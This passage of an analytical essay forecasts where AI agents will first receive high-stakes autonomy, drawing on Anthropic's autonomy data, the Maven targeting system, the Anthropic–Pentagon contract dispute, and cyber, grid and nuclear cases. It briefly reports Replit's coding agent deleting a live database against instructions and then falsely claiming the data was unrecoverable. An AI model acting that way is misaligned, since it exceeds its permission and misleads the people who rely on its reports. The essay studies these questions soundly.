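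## Extending the forecast to advanced AI agents

An AI agent can take on a new function without anyone buying a new machine. An agent that drafts invoices one day can pay them the next if a company connects it to another software tool or the developer releases a better model. The method used for weapons, cars and medical devices still works for agents, but several of its inputs change.

### What carries over from older machines

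The break-even error ratio applies unchanged to AI agents because it doesn't depend on hardware. The conditions that predicted early adoption of older machines apply less well. The best predictor was whether a machine worked in bounded surroundings, but agents work with open-ended text and software, where they can encounter almost anything. Programming is a partial exception, since an agent can run a program's tests and find out within minutes whether its change works.

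With AI agents, approval time shrinks the most. Waymo took almost nine years to get through California's permits, while a programmer can let a coding agent act without approval by changing one setting. The model question requires standing permission from a government body, but a bank or a software company often needs no permit to let an agent act alone, so a judge who looked for one would miss most civilian deployments. For agents, a better test is standing permission from whichever organisation runs the system.

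People can undo many of an agent's mistakes by restoring an old version of a file or refunding a payment. Small losses raise the break-even ratio, because the reviewer's wages soon exceed the losses that review prevents. But unlike a car crash, a security hole that an agent leaves in a program may go unnoticed for years, so an error rate based on discovered mistakes will be too low.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject the comparison with human error altogether. They argue that AI fails differently from people and less predictably, so average human performance is the wrong benchmark for systems that can kill. They prefer absolute limits like those that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed for nuclear power. His upper limit was about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the current death rate on American roads,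 and his design target was a thousand times lower. Absolute limits may well protect the public better against unfamiliar failures, but they are less useful for predicting adoption, because a company deciding whether to use an agent will usually compare it with the employee who does the job now.

### Where agents already act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public figures. The company, which develops the Claude models, studied sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and a random sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its public API.

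Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, where a turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would put these users on the loop. That is plausible, but the agent ran without interruption in 91 per cent of experienced users' turns, and the figures don't measure whether anyone was watching.

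The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, users' lack of trust limited delegation more than the models' ability did.

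The sample of customers' agents covers a wider range of work:

| Measure | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Some apparent human involvement, simplest tasks | 87% |
| Some apparent human involvement, most complex tasks | 67% |
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

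People were less involved in the complex tasks, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. The irreversible share amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, but Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which hardly counts as high-stakes. The percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the actions, and customers may check an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. The percentages also cover only one company's customers, up to early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of code projects on GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

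Agents have the most freedom in software. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Mistakes can still be serious. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but the customer restored it.

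Anthropic found that agents making cryptocurrency trades had an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but it could not tell whether the trades were real. Although older trading programs follow fixed rules, they have acted without approval for decades, and their mistakes can be permanent. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software.

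Customer service agents answer questions and sort requests, and most of this work is low-risk. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company liable. The damages came to only a few hundred dollars, which does little to deter companies from using such systems.

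Cyber defence comes closest to giving AI agents high-stakes authority. Security programs have long blocked suspicious files and disconnected infected computers without human approval. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. No AI agent caused the crash, but an agent with similar access could do similar damage. Agents can also repair software. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted in widely used programs and fixed 43 of them without human help.

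### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to put AI at the centre of how the American military fights. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He also told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. In the terms of the decision rule, Hegseth was treating human involvement as a major drawback.

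Daily work had not caught up by the autumn. A Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July, but in September an official complained of being unable to build any on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the official anonymously as saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. One official's experience is weak evidence, but it fits Steckler's point that military units often receive technology before they can use it well.

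### What people still approve in Maven

The US military's most important AI system for targeting is Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users go from sensor data to a strike on one screen. Maven combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and other sources. The US command for the Middle East used 179 such sources in 2024. Computer vision draws a yellow box around each likely target, and an analyst checks the label. A user then picks a target and sees a ranked list of weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

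Language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary words, and can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled this role in Maven until the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The figures of fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models, come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The official gave them to the journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven. GZERO Media (2026) describes the figures as targets that the system can process, whereas Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes them as targets that American forces hit.

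They are probably best read as claims about capacity. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but averaged about 340 a day over 38 days, for a total of 13,000. Manson told Tech Policy Press that even the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI. A force can also run short of munitions, aircraft or worthwhile targets long before it runs short of approvals.

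People therefore still approve the label, the target, the weapon and the strike, so they are in the loop by the model question's ten-second test. The value of their approval depends on how long they have to think. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people did nothing but check targets for 12 hours, they would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, but less than three minutes for each of 5,000. The real force has many more people, though Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check was already eroding.

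More accurate software could make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more mistakes by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped looking for errors. They also think early reports about Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve the people it flagged. In their account, targeting mistakes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. A commander can thus delegate a great deal by setting a threshold of acceptable uncertainty for a whole campaign, even if somebody still approves each strike.

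Some of the work that precedes targeting already happens without people. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produces intelligence reports that "no human hands" have touched, according to Hvylya. General Chris Donahue, who commands American land forces in Europe and helped pioneer Maven's use, expects targeting to be automated too. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, quotes Donahue as saying that "all this stuff will become automated".

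### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help it use advanced AI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When Hegseth demanded terms allowing "any lawful use", Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition.

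| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its removal within 180 days |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, provisionally sides with Anthropic |
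| April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel label under a different law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He argued that the government may buy scattered records without a warrant, that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not dependable enough to control them, though he accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the Pentagon's revised wording made "virtually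 no progress" on either point.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, an American radio station. He objected to letting a supplier set the terms, and Common Dreams quotes his warning that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. After the August ruling, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to control lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

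Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Both sides said they did not want these uses now, but they disagreed over who should decide if that changed. The Pentagon's worry about dependence is reasonable, since a supplier that can restrict its product might do so in wartime. But the Pentagon could address that worry by changing suppliers. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further and blacklist the company.

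Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In California, Judge Lin called the government's justification "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*) and found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised. The Washington case was decided under a different rule, so both rulings can stand (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It is listed as still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United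 States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns, but its published contract language permits all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 might not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so OpenAI's clause gives less protection than a fixed prohibition.

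The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved, and that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The change took about seven months, a month longer than the department had allowed but far less time than a new weapon takes. Forecasters should therefore expect one company's refusal to delay military use of AI agents by months at most, unless several leading companies refuse together.

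### Three candidates for the first high-stakes authority

No organisation has publicly given a general-purpose AI agent standing permission to take actions that could kill someone and that nobody could stop in time. This might happen in the software that runs civilian infrastructure, in cyber defence or in battlefield command. The invented figures below show why the decision rule gives each a different break-even ratio.

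For software, suppose a reviewer costs $50 per change and two in every 1,000 changes approved by people cause a failure. For cyber defence, suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts are real attacks, each attack does extra damage while its alert waits for a person, and staff disconnect 10 harmless computers by mistake. For battlefield command, suppose people order 10 wrong strikes in 1,000, each as bad as 20 failed strikes, and some targets escape while a strike awaits approval. Again, *b* is how many times as bad a machine's mistake is as a person's.

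| 1,000 decisions about | Losses from people's mistakes | Cost of keeping a person | Ratio if *b* = 1 | Ratio if *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for an online shop | 2 × $10,000 | $50,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Software for a power grid | 2 × $5 million | $50,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cyber alerts in an office | 10 × $5,000 | 50 × $10,000 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Cyber alerts in a hospital | 10 × $500,000 | 50 × $100,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
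| Strikes in a one-sided air war | 10 × 20 failed strikes | 20 failed strikes | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Strikes in a war between great powers | 10 × 20 failed strikes | 300 failed strikes | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The online shop and the office are not high-stakes and can tolerate a mediocre agent, which helps explain why companies already give agents so much freedom there. At the power grid, a reviewer costs almost nothing compared with a blackout, so the agent has to be at least as good as the engineer before it works without review. At the hospital, attackers who lock the computers endanger patients and may need only minutes to spread, so waiting for a person on the security team can do as much harm as that person's mistakes.

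Cyber defence is therefore the most likely of the three to come first. Its agents would extend what security software does now, and if one disconnects a computer by mistake, an administrator can usually reconnect it. The same system might work in an office for a year before a hospital trusted it, and a battlefield system can't easily build up that kind of record. Infrastructure software probably comes next. Grid operators already use automatic protection that cuts power within a fraction of a second, but they have little reason to let an agent rewrite the controls unsupervised when an engineer has time to check the changes.

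Battlefield command probably comes last in peacetime. American forces in Iran had time to approve about 340 strikes a day, so removing human approval would have gained them little. Outsiders also can't tell whether Maven meets any ratio, because they have no measure of how often its suggestions are wrong.

Annual rates of 0.30 for cyber defence, 0.15 for infrastructure and 0.05 for battlefield command would fit that order, although the exact numbers are guesses. At these rates, cyber defence has a 60 per cent chance of coming first, infrastructure 30 per cent and battlefield command 10 per cent. Armed forces also defend networks, so if they have a one-in-five chance of being first within cyber defence, the military's total chance of deploying first is 22 per cent. In a war between great powers, the battlefield rate might rise to 0.25, which would raise the military's total to about 44 per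 cent.

Other events could change the order. An agent that wrongly shut down an intensive care unit could set back autonomous cyber defence for years, as the dragging accident set back Cruise. Faster attacks would have the opposite effect, because waiting for a person would allow more damage. Insurers could delay autonomy in infrastructure by refusing to cover unsupervised changes. Autonomy in battlefield command depends heavily on whether the Pentagon's revised directive covers targeting software, as Bondar and Mande propose. If it doesn't, Maven could move from suggesting strikes to ordering them without the senior review that an autonomous drone needs.

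### Keeping people in control of nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the one area where several governments have publicly ruled out full delegation. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public commitment. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

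The decision rule favours the same restraint. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a person usually has some time to judge a warning. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic whoever made it, and no trial could measure a machine's error rate at judging warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

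A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may calculate differently. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could transmit launch orders if the Soviet command was destroyed, although by most accounts duty officers still had to make the final decision. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated response because newer missiles leave less time to react.

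The commitments are also limited, since no treaty contains them and inspectors could not easily check them. The American draft of a political declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons in February 2023, but the version nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 left it out. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still filter the warnings and shape the options a president sees. The American promise also covers informing that decision. Even so, the commitments probably make launching nuclear weapons the last military function a major power would hand to an agent in peacetime.

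### Whether military delegation matters more

Some people who expect civilians to go first still think the military case deserves more attention, partly because of the risk of escalation. If two armies let agents order strikes, each agent could respond to the other's moves within seconds, and a false alarm could become a battle before any leader heard about it. Trading programs have caused sudden crashes in a similar way, but an exchange can halt trading, while no comparable authority can halt a war. Cyber defence carries some of the same danger, though, because an agent that strikes back at an attacker's network could hit a hospital in another country. A ban on automatic counterattacks would be useful in both settings.

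Soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that wants to use force against its own people currently needs thousands of them to cooperate. Maven let about 20 people do work that once took more than 2,000. If agents took over command as well, fewer people could object or warn the public. Automating the targeting cell removes only some of the people who could refuse, because strikes still need pilots, mechanics and gunners. This safeguard weakens as drones replace pilots, and it hardly applies to surveillance, which needs no weapons crews.

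Khlaaf and Myers West argue instead that talk of an arms race with China leads governments to accept risks that would be rejected in democratic debate. They fear that the damage would spread to hospitals and power stations, because military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems. Yet they accept that civilian practice also influences the military, and in AI the technology has mostly moved from civilian companies to the armed forces. How those companies test and release models may shape military practice at least as much as the Pentagon's standards shape civilian practice. The Navy's grounding of the Fire Scout also suggests that armed forces don't lower their standards everywhere.

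Secrecy may be the hardest problem to answer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A mistaken strike abroad may leave no public record, so the kinds of mistakes that would prompt a civilian regulator to act could continue for years. Supporters of early civilian use reply that it gives everyone, including armies, a chance to learn how agents fail while the mistakes are less harmful and easier to see. That experience helps with faults in the underlying model, which both settings share, but much less with enemy deception, which a commander's agent would face every day and a hospital's agent may rarely face.
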